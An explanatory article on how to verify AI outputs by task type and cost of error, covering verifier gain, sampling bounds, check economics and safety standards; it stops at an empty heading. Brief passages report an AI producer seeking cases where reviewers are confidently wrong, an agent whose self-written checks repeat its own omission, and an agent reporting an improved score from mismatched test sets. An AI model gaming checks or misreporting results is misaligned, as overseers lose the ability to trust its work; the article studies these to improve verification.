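# Choosing How to Verify AI Outputs by Task Type and Cost of Error

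## What it means to check an AI output

Verifying an AI output means deciding whether it is fit to use, whether it is an answer, a program, a summary, or a forecast. Most of the systems that produce these outputs are large language models, which generate text and code from patterns in their training data. Their output tends to read equally well whether it is right or wrong, so people check it by other means, such as recomputing a figure, running tests on a program, looking for a mathematical proof, using a second model to grade the output, or asking an expert to review it. A check that is conclusive for one task can be nearly useless for another.

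Four hypothetical tasks illustrate the differences. In the first, a language model calculates a drug dose for a child from the child's weight and a published dosing rule. In the second, it writes control software for an infusion pump, which must keep the flow of a drug within limits whatever its sensor readings. In the third, it summarises a patient's record of several hundred pages in one page for a doctor taking over the case. In the fourth, it drafts an intelligence assessment of whether a neighbouring state's troop movements are an exercise or preparation for an attack.

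### Checking one output and evaluating a system

Checking whether a model's dose is right for a particular child is different from measuring how often the model gets doses right, and evidence about either is poor evidence about the other. An error rate of one in a thousand doesn't show which dose is wrong, and one correct dose is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

Long before language models, computer scientists separated the question of whether a particular answer is correct from the question of whether the program that produced it is correct. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008) credits Blum and Kannan, among others, with the move in the mid-1980s from verifying a whole program to considering its correctness input by input. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that return a certificate of correctness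 with every answer. Suppose someone wants to know whether the points of a network can be coloured red and blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program returns yes or no. A certifying program returns the colouring with a yes, and with a no it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines, which cannot be coloured this way. The user can check either one without trusting the program, and so learn that this answer is correct without learning whether the program is. The checker needs care too. Alkassar and colleagues admit that one published checker for a different problem lacked a necessary test.

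Evaluating a system means measuring it over many cases, and the result holds only for cases of that kind. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a proposal for outside bodies that would assess AI tools, would tie every finding to stated users, inputs and conditions, never to a model family or brand. The same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening warrants an assessment. An evaluation helps a hospital decide whether to use a model for dosing, but it does not replace checking each dose.

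### Requirement, specification and verdict

A requirement is what the output must achieve in the world. Tan (2026) notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that people generally state requirements in ordinary language, that it may be impossible for any computer to decide whether an output meets one, and that competent experts may disagree about it. A specification is a precise, checkable statement of part of the requirement. In Tan's framework, it comes with a declared scope and a version number. For the drug dose, the requirement is to treat this child without harm. The specification might be that the dose equals weight times a fixed number of milligrams per kilogram, up to a stated maximum. Gaps between the specification and the requirement are a separate source of failure. For example, if the rule leaves out kidney function, a dose can satisfy it and still injure a child whose kidneys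 are failing.

A verifier is any procedure, program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output. It can go wrong in two ways. Take 1,000 calculated doses, of which 900 are correct, and an invented verifier with these results:

| | Correct output (900) | Wrong output (100) |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts (875)** | 855 correct accepts | 20 false accepts |
| **Verifier rejects (125)** | 45 false rejects | 80 correct rejects |

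A false accept is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false reject is a correct output that it rejects. Coverage is the share of outputs that the check accepts without passing them to another check. In the example, coverage is 87.5%, and 2.3% of the accepted doses are wrong, compared with 10% of doses before the check. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this kind of improvement "verifier gain". It is the proportion of accepted answers that are correct minus the proportion that were correct before the check, which is 7.7 percentage points here. Verifier gain is more informative than the verifier's accuracy, because a verifier that accepted every dose would be 90% accurate but have a gain of zero.

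A sound verifier never accepts an output that breaks the specification, but it may reject any number of outputs that meet it. Tan treats these false rejects as a loss of efficiency, not of assurance. A verifier that rejected everything would be sound, so anyone offering a sound check should also report its coverage. Soundness is also relative to the specification, so a sound checker of the dosing rule would pass the dose for the child with failing kidneys.

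Omissions need a separate check. Putting 2 into the equation x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but does not reveal that −2 is another. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this a blind spot of every method that tests only the candidates put forward, and argues that more sampling cannot remove it. The paper's case studies are small, but the argument is logical and does not depend on them. Someone checking the summary of the patient's record could trace every sentence to its source and never notice that the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy.

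### Why checking is often easier than producing

Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour of trial and error, but checking a filled-in grid only requires confirming that it keeps the printed digits and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. The gap is larger for factorisation. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Internet encryption depends on this difference.

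*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), is the best-known recent statement of the idea that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Other tasks take about as much work to verify as to solve, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where the checker more or less repeats the sum. Still others are harder to verify. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but testing it would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make verification easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases lets a reviewer check code without reading it.

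Wei derives a "verifier's law" from this, which is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable in this sense when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. The supporting evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. This evidence is a little circular because, as Wei also says, benchmarks that are hard to verify are less likely to become popular. If the law is even roughly right, though, models will be weakest on the tasks where users find errors hardest to catch.

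Experiments support the asymmetry only for some tasks. Lu and colleagues ran 37 open models, from 2025 or earlier, on nine benchmarks. Verification brought larger gains on sudoku, a logic puzzle called 3SAT and school mathematics than on questions of fact and specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted how often models called search tools on questions that require long web searches. On most benchmarks, confirming an answer took fewer calls than finding one, and the difference grew as the questions got harder.

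In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A judge that approved every step would have an accuracy equal to the share of correct steps, so the result shows that the models caught some of their errors, but not that catching them was easy.

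In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. The researchers then retrained the models on a changed version of each fact. The models gave the new answer, but when asked to verify, they confirmed the old one as well. A model retrained this way might approve both a withdrawn dose limit and its replacement, which is a good reason to check a dose against the current published rule rather than a model's memory.

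### When checking is harder

One of Wei's examples is a website on the scale of Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but which any layperson can quickly see is working. The layperson sees only that pages load, though, and no amount of browsing will show whether the site withstands every attack.

Users of the forum LessWrong have argued at length over how easy verification is, because the answer affects whether people can safely delegate work to AI systems. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post there, gives a best guess that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy". Critics say this intuition comes from a biased sample, because people think of problems like sudoku and factorisation. These belong to NP, a class of problems that computer scientists define by how quickly solutions can be checked. Outside NP, checking can be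 harder than solving. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether any given program will halt, a result that Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* dates to Alan Turing in 1936. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. As the newsletter Computer Things explains, this rules out a perfect bug finder for all programs, but checks can still succeed on particular kinds of program.

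Defenders reply that a reviewer who cannot see that a program halts can reject it and ask for a plainer one, or for one with a proof attached. Critics answer that this works only when the reviewer notices the difficulty. A producer trying to get its work accepted will look for cases in which the reviewer is confident but wrong, and it has the most opportunity to do so when the claim covers every possible input, as in "this code has no security hole." Defenders point out that a specific hole is easy to confirm once found, so other AI systems can search for holes. Another participant objected that finding and fixing holes one at a time never provides assurance that none remain.

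One run of the pump software is enough to confirm that a certain sensor reading makes the pump overdose, but successful runs cannot show that no reading does so unless they cover every possible reading. It also helps if reviewers can reject unclear work. Certifying algorithms in effect build this in, since an answer without a valid certificate fails the check. However, reviewers who can reject unclear work will also reject correct work more often, and they can still be confident and wrong about the work they accept.

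### The properties that decide which checks are possible

The first question is whether a correct answer exists. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) as the ceiling on reliability for a model of any size, where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the input resolves. The shortfall, 1 − R*, can come from missing information and from differences of taste or judgement. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if the shortfall is zero, as in arithmetic. A task is "ideally verifiable" if missing information accounts for the whole shortfall, as in medical diagnosis, where more tests can help. It is unverifiable if taste plays a part, as in creative writing. No fixed verifier can be perfect on an unverifiable task, because it has only the input and the output, while the right verdict varies with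 the judge.

In *LLM's Verification Problem*, Mochen Yang (2026) sorts tasks mainly by how much work they take to verify. Leaving subjective tasks aside, Yang divides the rest into those that take less work to verify than to solve (code, mathematics, whether a web address is real) and those that take nearly as much, such as translation. Yang's scheme and Majumdar's can classify the same task differently. For example, extracting one number from each of a million untidy PDF files takes a lot of work to verify on Yang's account, because someone must open each file and find the number again. By Majumdar's definition the task is fully verifiable, because the files determine the answer. Yang's division is more useful for choosing a method, because a task that is verifiable in Majumdar's sense may still take too much work to check.

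Yang also argues that pairing a solving model with a verifying model is circular when verifying is as hard as solving. Lu and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found that models more readily accepted wrong answers that resembled their own, and that gains were largest when the solver and verifier came from different model families. So a second model can help to the extent that it makes different mistakes. The gains were still smaller on knowledge questions, where Yang's objection mostly holds.

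Whether a right answer exists and whether anyone can write the requirement down precisely are separate questions. A program can test a flow limit in millilitres per hour, but someone would have to turn "mention whatever the next doctor needs to know" into rules before a program could test it, and those rules would leave out much of what it means.

An error rate can be measured only for a task that recurs, because a one-off judgement has no population of cases. Tan works through the simplest situation, in which the rule for accepting outputs is fixed in advance, the cases are independent and reviewers find no errors among k accepted outputs. The error rate among accepted outputs is then at most about 3/k, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 error-free cases, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. The bound applies only to the model version and population of cases tested, so a material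 change in either requires a new measurement.

The last property is how soon an error shows. People can correct mistakes that surface quickly and learn from them how far to trust the system, but when mistakes take years to surface, the check before release is nearly the only protection.

| Task | Correct answer? | Precise requirement? | Similar cases? | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
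| Drug dose | Yes, given full patient data | Mostly | Daily | Hours or days, sometimes never |
| Pump software | Yes, for stated limits | Mostly | Many runs of one design | When a rare input triggers it |
| Record summary | Several acceptable, many wrong | For accuracy, less so for omissions | Daily | When a doctor acts on it |
| Intelligence assessment | Sometimes not yet | Hardly | Seldom | Months or years, or never |

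The intelligence assessment fits neither taxonomy well. If the neighbouring state's leaders have not made up their minds, there is no fact to collect yet, but the question is hardly a matter of taste.

### Five methods

Tan warns against placing methods of assurance on a single scale, because they give different kinds of guarantee. Fixed rules either construct an answer or test it with a program that always returns the same verdict for the same answer, as when a few lines of code recompute the dose. Formal proof uses a machine-checked derivation to show that a specification holds in every case it covers, as the pump's flow limit requires. In graded evaluation, experts or a language model score the output against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. This suits a summary of a record. A process check examines the steps, sources or actions behind an output, such as the reports on which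 an assessment rests. In human review, an authorised person decides whether to release, correct or reject a particular output. This establishes who made the decision but does not, by itself, show that it was right.

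## How the cost of an error decides how much checking is worth

In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant John D. Cook suggests judging a possible use of AI by the cost of an error and the cost of validation, and he plots tasks on those two axes. Image generation is low on both, because a bad picture seldom does harm and a glance is enough to judge it. Generated code can fall anywhere on the chart. Experienced programmers can find the mistakes in code they could have written themselves, but a non-programmer shouldn't be generating code for a safety-critical system. Where both costs are high, Cook recommends making errors less harmful or validation easier.

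The chart doesn't show how often errors occur or how many of them a check would find. With those two quantities, we can calculate how much a check is worth.

### The value of a check per output

Suppose that a proportion p of outputs is wrong and that a check catches a proportion d of the wrong ones. A released error costs L, while a caught one costs h to correct, so the check saves p·d·(L − h) per output on average. It also turns away a proportion f of the correct outputs. Each of these false rejects costs r, perhaps for a delay or a second look, which comes to (1 − p)·f·r per output. The check itself costs c whether the output is right or wrong. Its net value per output is therefore:

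V = p·d·(L − h) − (1 − p)·f·r − c

The check is worth running if V is positive. With an error rate of 2% and h and f set to zero, a person who charges $10 per output and catches 70% of errors saves 0.02 × 0.7 × L, or 0.014L, per output, so this check is worth running once L exceeds about $714. A program that costs one cent per output and catches 40% of errors is worth running once L exceeds $1.25. The last column below assumes that each check also rejects 5% of correct outputs, at a cost of $10 each.

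| Check | Cost per output | Errors caught | Break-even loss | Break-even loss with false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | $0.01 | 40% | $1.25 | $62.50 |
| Person | $10 | 70% | $714 | $749 |

The false rejects add 49 cents per output, which is small compared with the person's fee but 49 times the cost of running the program. When nearly every output is correct, the false-reject rate can determine whether a cheap check is worth running.

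A check can have a positive V and still be a worse choice than another check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) compares neighbouring levels of checking and treats a stronger check as worth its extra cost only if the additional errors it catches would have cost more. In the example without false rejects, the person catches six more errors per thousand outputs than the program and costs $9.99 more per output, so the person is the better choice only when L exceeds $1,665. At a loss of $1,000, the human check is worth its cost, but the program has a higher V. In the paper's model, a check stops only errors inherited from earlier steps, so even a perfect check has limited value if most errors are new. For the same reason, d has to be the share of all errors that the check catches, where "all errors" includes kinds it does not look for.

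The cost of correction, h, can be as high as the cost of doing the task by hand, which is what *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes. The cost of the check, c, is easy to underestimate. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, divide it into the work of putting an output into checkable form, checking it, and establishing that the check is reliable. In their invented example, a research agent reports a score of 58.1, up from 52.3, but the two scores come from different test sets. Rerunning the experiment takes about 40 minutes of computing and confirms the 58.1, but doesn't reveal the mismatch. Comparing the two configuration files reveals it in about three seconds.

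*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measured how much checking adds to the cost of running AI coding agents. When the agent's own model checked every step, a run cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as one without checks. Using a small local verifier reduced this to 2.1 to 2.3 times. Checks can offset some of the added cost by shortening runs, but self-checks at every step would have to shorten a run by 66% to offset all of it, and the largest reduction observed was 19%. These figures cover only computing costs, so a high enough L could still justify the checks.

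The effort of human review depends on how much of the output reviewers have to read. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services. When the tool stated no confidence, reviewers had to check 100% of the output because they had no basis for skipping any of it. Asking the tool to cite sources and state its confidence reduced this to 49%, and the errors left after review stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but this took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool, stayed within the error limit in only 16 of 20 configurations and did not detectably improve accuracy.

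### Where expected loss misleads

V is an average, so it suits losses that an organisation can absorb repeatedly. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1,000, but a company can plan for the certain loss and may not survive the large one. Deaths are worse still, because no later saving makes up for them and people disagree about how much money a life is worth. For harms like these, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable probability first, then compare costs only among the checks that meet it. Sometimes it is cheaper to make the action reversible, for example by holding a payment for a day before it leaves the bank.

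The formula's result also depends on whose loss is counted. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models the worker who chooses how carefully to check separately from the institution that relies on the work. If the human check above costs the worker $10 of effort, and an undetected error costs the worker $200 in rework but a patient $50,000, the check loses $7.20 per output when we count the worker's loss and gains $690 when we count the patient's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses an economic model to predict that pressure to skip checks will grow, because computing keeps making automation cheaper while slow feedback and scarce expertise make verification more expensive. Firms then have a reason to release unverified work and let hidden risks build up.

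A 2% error rate in 1,000 doses could mean 20 unrelated mistakes, or one outdated dose limit applied to 20 children. A checker who relies on the same outdated limit will miss all 20. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a verifier that can fail together with the AI workers it checks. In one of its settings, the verifier errs in 2% of ordinary cases and in every shared failure. If shared failures make up 10% of cases, the verifier's overall error rate is 11.8%, and most of its errors occur where the workers are least reliable. But a reviewer who notices a repeated mistake can correct every instance of it, so V can greatly understate the value of checking the first few outputs of a new system.

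### What a sample can establish

The values of p and d usually come from a sample of outputs that someone has checked for correctness. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit, testers need enough error-free cases that a system at the limit would produce such a run at most 5% of the time. This gives Tan's figures of 299 cases for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ and 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ are both just under 0.05. Allowing one error raises the number for the 1% limit to 473. At $10 a review, a test with no errors allowed costs about $3,000 for a 1% limit, $30,000 for 0.1%, and $30 million for one in a million.

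The testers must also be able to recognise errors. In Ahuja's study, one answer key wrongly said that a client met the legal size thresholds for a category. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed, and the error was found only because a result looked implausible.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

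*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software required to have a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. This implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

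Some engineers hoped to predict reliability by extrapolating from the rate at which testing uncovers bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, it predicted that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the software was reliable enough, and that the last bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear. They found an exception in systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could complete the expected test in 16 days. Many AI tasks are similar because testers can run thousands of cases in parallel. But, as Butler and Finelli point out, testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it.

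Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises, to examine how much confidence failure-free operation justifies. An observer who starts with no view about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failure. To give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would therefore have to watch it for a billion hours, unless they had strong reasons for confidence beforehand. A developer's good record supplies little of that confidence, because even after ten successes in ten projects, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of only 11/12 that the next will succeed. Formal proof does not require sampling, but it applies to a description of the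 product and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

The requirement of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours is less strict than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and this counts only one of the many critical systems on board. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they note that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible. The doubt is now whether the test equipment, and whatever is used to judge the answers, can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system and on how much testing people can afford.

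Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the statistical approach to software altogether, because it assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every run. If a program that mishandles 29 February had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Unlike such a program, a language model can give different answers to the same question, but a change in the cases it receives can invalidate its test record in much the same way. Daniels and Tudor were answering Ladkin and Littlewood, who argued in 2016 that software failures can be treated as random because nobody knows when a program will receive an input that makes it fail. Littlewood and Strigini had also defended probability in 2011 as the natural way to express uncertainty about a system. Neither side thinks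 that a clean test record establishes extreme reliability.

Aircraft software nonetheless wins approval. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offers an explanation. Let a be the probability, judged from careful development and review, that the software has no relevant faults, and let q be its chance of failing on a flight if it has one. The probability of n flights without failure is a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ, which never falls below a. For the remaining risk, certifiers need only enough evidence to cover a small fleet for, say, six months. Failure-free service in that period then supports the next six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers in this account still need testing. The argument also applies only partly to language models, since a model known to make errors has a = 0. Releasing such a model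 in stages can still limit the number of people affected before problems appear.

### What *The Verification Tax* proves

A model's stated confidence could reduce the checking needed if reviewers could safely skip the outputs with the highest confidence. For that, stated confidence has to match accuracy, so that about 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence are correct. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves limits on how precisely anyone can estimate this error from a sample.

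Wang shows how precisely testers can estimate a model's calibration, or how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, from m outputs they know to be right or wrong. If the model has error rate ε and the gap between confidence and accuracy changes with confidence at a rate of at most s, the best possible method has a worst-case average estimation error proportional to (sε/m)^(1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving this error therefore takes eight times as many labelled outputs. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam-style questions, Wang puts the smallest difference that testers can reliably detect at about 0.028 for calibration and 0.006 for accuracy, for a model that gets 16% of answers wrong. Testers may thus have enough data to show that one model is more accurate than another, but too little to show that it is better calibrated.

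Wang sums up the result as "better models are harder to audit", but the estimate gets worse only relative to the error rate, which matters if testers want the same relative precision. If errors become eight times rarer, the estimation error halves, so the estimate improves in absolute terms. Detection also has a threshold near m·ε = 1, where m is the number of labelled outputs and ε is the error rate. With a 1% error rate and far fewer than 100 labelled outputs, no method can reliably detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate.

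Wang also proves that, without labels, any estimate of calibration error can be wrong by at least one half in the worst case (for s of at least 1), even if a second model does the judging. The proof compares two situations in which the model's outputs are identical but the true answers differ. Wang applies the conclusion to detecting hallucinations as well, but a second model could still catch a wrong sum, because recomputing the sum in effect produces a label. In Wang's own MMLU data, the rank correlations between confidence and correctness were 0.55 to 0.95 for three models. The theorem rules out a guarantee about calibration based on unlabelled outputs alone. Testers who have labels can reduce the estimation error to a multiple of √(ε/m) by choosing which confidence levels to examine.

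### Auditing part of an output

Long outputs raise a similar problem, because a reviewer may have time to check only some of the claims. If a patient summary contains 100 claims and two are false, a reviewer who checks ten at random will miss both with probability (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 81%. The reviewer would have to check 78 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, or 95 claims if only one were false.

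*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) examines how much a clean audit should raise confidence in the whole document. If half of such summaries are error-free and the other half each contain two false claims, passing the ten-claim audit raises the probability that a summary is error-free from 50% to only 55%.

The experiments used claims from FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset that records whether evidence supports each claim. Documents ranged from 10 to 80 claims, with 1,000 sound and 1,000 flawed documents for every setting, and each document received 20 random audits. When audits checked five claims and flawed documents contained two false ones, flawed documents passed 22% of the time at 10 claims and 88% at 80. The probability that a passing document was sound fell from 82% to 53%. Adding true statements to a flawed document therefore made it more likely to pass and made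 a pass less informative. When the number of false claims grew in proportion to length, the probability that a passing document was sound fell only from 82% to 76%. Results on a second dataset, FEVER, were nearly identical.

The dataset's labels were a perfect checker and the samples were random, so the results were bound to follow the formula closely. They show the size of the effect but don't test how reviewers perform on real AI-written documents. It is more useful to relate the amount of checking to the harm an error would do. If the loss from accepting a flawed document is four times the gain from accepting a sound one, a reviewer should accept only when the document is at least 80% likely to be sound. For 80 claims, with the same even odds and two possible errors, that means checking 40 of them. If the loss is nine times the gain, it means checking 53. In practice, some claims matter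 more than others, so someone reviewing a patient summary would do better to check drugs and allergies first than to choose claims at random.

### How safety standards tie rigour to severity

Engineers had to decide how much checking was enough long before language models existed, and their standards generally start from the harm a failure could do. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and a higher level requires a lower probability of failure. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* describes a chart for choosing the level that takes into account the likelihood of the dangerous event and the harm it would do. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, engineers state the probability of failure each time a system is needed if that is no more than once a year, and failures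 per hour if it is needed more often or continuously.

For a function that acts only occasionally, SIL 1 allows a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and SIL 4 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. According to an annex that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, supporting SIL 1 with 95% confidence takes 300 failure-free uses, and supporting SIL 4 takes 300,000. This is the sampling rule above in another form. For a function that runs continuously, such as the infusion pump's flow control, SIL 4 would take 3 billion failure-free hours.

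DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, bases the amount of work required on how severe a failure would be. According to SAE's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, developers place each system in one of five categories, from "Catastrophic" to "No Effect", which correspond to levels A to E. Rushby and colleagues count 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. The levels also differ in how many objectives require independence, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines as verification by someone who did not produce the item. Someone still has to show that the work succeeded. DO-178C gives no failure rates and warns against inferring one from a level. Littlewood and Strigini made a related complaint about IEC 61508 in 2011, when its users still had not agreed on what following the practices for a given safety integrity level shows about the finished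 system.

ASME V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices, bases the rigour it requires on both the consequence of a wrong decision and how much the decision relies on the model. The US medical regulator, the FDA, recognises the standard and issued guidance on using it in November 2023. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies it to two uses of the same simulation. In one, the simulation was the only evidence that adding screw holes would not weaken a plate. In the other, it supplemented physical tests of new plate shapes. The consequence of error was medium in both cases, but the stand-alone use carried the higher model risk. Park and Lee then applied the stricter checks to both uses and varied only how closely the results had to agree, so their study does not show how much work the distinction saves. By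 the same reasoning, an AI-calculated dose that goes straight to the pump needs stricter checking than one that a pharmacist also works out independently, although an overdose would do the child the same harm in either case.

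## Answers built or checked by fixed rules

Anyone who has a child's weight and the dosing rule can calculate the dose without a language model. Fixed rules can produce or check answers like this in three ways. Ordinary software can compute the answer, with the model supplying the inputs or not being used at all. Testers can start with known answers and write questions that lead to them, then check whether the model's output matches exactly. Or the model can write freely, and a program can accept or reject the result.

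### Computing the dose or checking it

Suppose the rule is 15 mg per kilogram, up to 1,000 mg, and the child weighs 18 kg. If software computes the dose, the model only has to find the drug and the weight in the record. The software converts the weight to kilograms if necessary, multiplies it by 15, applies the maximum and writes "270 mg". This is deterministic construction, in which the rules guarantee a correct answer if the inputs are right. The model cannot misplace a decimal point in the dose because the software writes it. The model can still pick the wrong number from the record, such as the child's birth weight, so it is safer for the software to read the weight field directly.

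If the model writes the whole prescription, a program can read the dose and its unit from the text, recompute the dose and compare the two. This executable check would reject both 2,700 mg and 270 g. But the program has to take the weight from the record. If it uses the weight the model quoted, and the model misread it, the program will accept the wrong dose.

| Error | Software computes the dose | Model writes the dose, program checks it |
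|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Cannot arise | Program rejects it |
| Grams instead of milligrams | Cannot arise | Program rejects it |
| Dose above the maximum | Software caps it | Program rejects it |
| Model misreads the weight | Harmless if software reads the field itself | Program rejects it if it reads the field itself |
| Wrong weight in the record | Passes | Passes |

Suppose a nurse weighed the child in pounds and typed 40 into a field meant for kilograms. Both arrangements would then give 600 mg, which is more than twice the right dose but well below the maximum. A program could compare the weight with the usual range for the child's age and flag 40 kg for a five-year-old. It would not flag 21 kg copied from another child's record, because that weight falls within the range.

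If software can compute a dose, having the model write it first adds little. Executable checks are more useful when an answer is hard to produce but easy to test, as with a hospital timetable or a computer program.

### Building questions from known answers

To learn how well a system calculates doses in general, testers need many cases with known answers. For example, they can write a fictional record for an 18 kg child, add a few irrelevant weights, and know in advance that the correct dose is 270 mg.

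*Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 tasks of this kind, such as costing a product from its parts and auditing airline bookings. Each task depends on private conventions that a model could not guess. In the costing task, for example, a 12% overhead compounds at every level of assembly and a missing price counts as zero. The conventions are in a short document that the task instructions never mention. Independent programs recompute the reference answers, and the checker compares the agent's values with those answers, typically to within 0.0001.

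An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 passed 51 of 75 attempts with the document and none without it. On the costing task, it passed all five attempts with the correct document and failed all five with a version that changed three conventions to plausible alternatives, such as a 15% overhead. So the agent was following the document, and the check could distinguish answers based on the correct version from answers based on the altered one.

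A costing with a 15% overhead might be competent work, though. An exact comparison tests agreement with a convention as well as skill, and Tian and colleagues accept that passing is not the same as professional competence. A failure also doesn't show what went wrong. A second agent, running Qwen3.6-Plus, failed all ten attempts at two of the tasks even with the document. When the researchers put the conventions and data for these tasks directly into a conversation, the same model gave the right answer all 20 times. Its earlier failures probably came from handling files and tools, not from the rules or the arithmetic.

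### What a program can check

Format checks confirm that a prescription has a drug, a number, a unit and a frequency. Constraint checks test whether an answer stays within limits that every acceptable answer must obey, such as no surgeon being in two operating rooms at once. Cook's *Automation and Validation* gives the example of a transaction whose inputs must equal its outputs, and calls such consistency checks necessary but not sufficient. The accounts can balance even if the money went to the wrong person.

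A program can also search a source for a quoted sentence, or confirm that a cited paper exists and has the stated date. These checks catch invented references and altered quotations, but they don't show that the source supports the claim. For example, an AI could quote "No known allergies" exactly from a patient's record but miss a later page that corrects it.

Some answers can come with a certificate, like the colouring in the earlier example of a certifying program. Cook mentions certificates for optimisation, equations and prime numbers. Suppose a pharmacy can make at most four batches of medicine, of which at most three can be drug A. A batch of A is worth 3 and a batch of drug B is worth 2. A model proposes three batches of A and one of B, worth 11 in total. To show that no plan is worth more, it adds twice the first limit to the second:

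2(A + B) + A ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, so 3A + 2B ≤ 11

The left side of the last inequality is the value of any plan. The checker only has to confirm a few sums.

### Checks that repeat the author's mistake

The model that produces an answer often also writes the check for it. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to schedule 36 operations across 12 operating-room sessions. The rooms shared a single robotic scope, but the agent left this limit out of both its scheduling program and the checks it wrote for that program. The checks therefore passed a schedule that needed the scope in two rooms at once, and an independent evaluation later rejected it.

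VERAS, the system the researchers built in response, tests the final decisions against the original task statement and data. Each check records which requirements it covers. If any remain uncovered, a second agent that does not share the first agent's history looks for violations. With GPT-5.4, VERAS solved 46 of 107 planning and scheduling tasks, compared with a published result of 38 for the same model in the Codex coding agent. The comparison probably favours VERAS, because its designers developed it on these tasks and did not match the amount of computing the two systems used.

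On six of the harder tasks, VERAS solved five, but only three without its fixed checks and none without the second agent. Six tasks are too few to measure either effect, but the results suggest that looking for forgotten requirements matters at least as much as testing the listed ones. Ma and colleagues also caution that a clean result covers only the constraints someone has turned into checks.

A check must also run where the system being checked cannot read or change it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment that used a repaired PHP interpreter to help evaluate its own test results.

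### How often software tests accept wrong code

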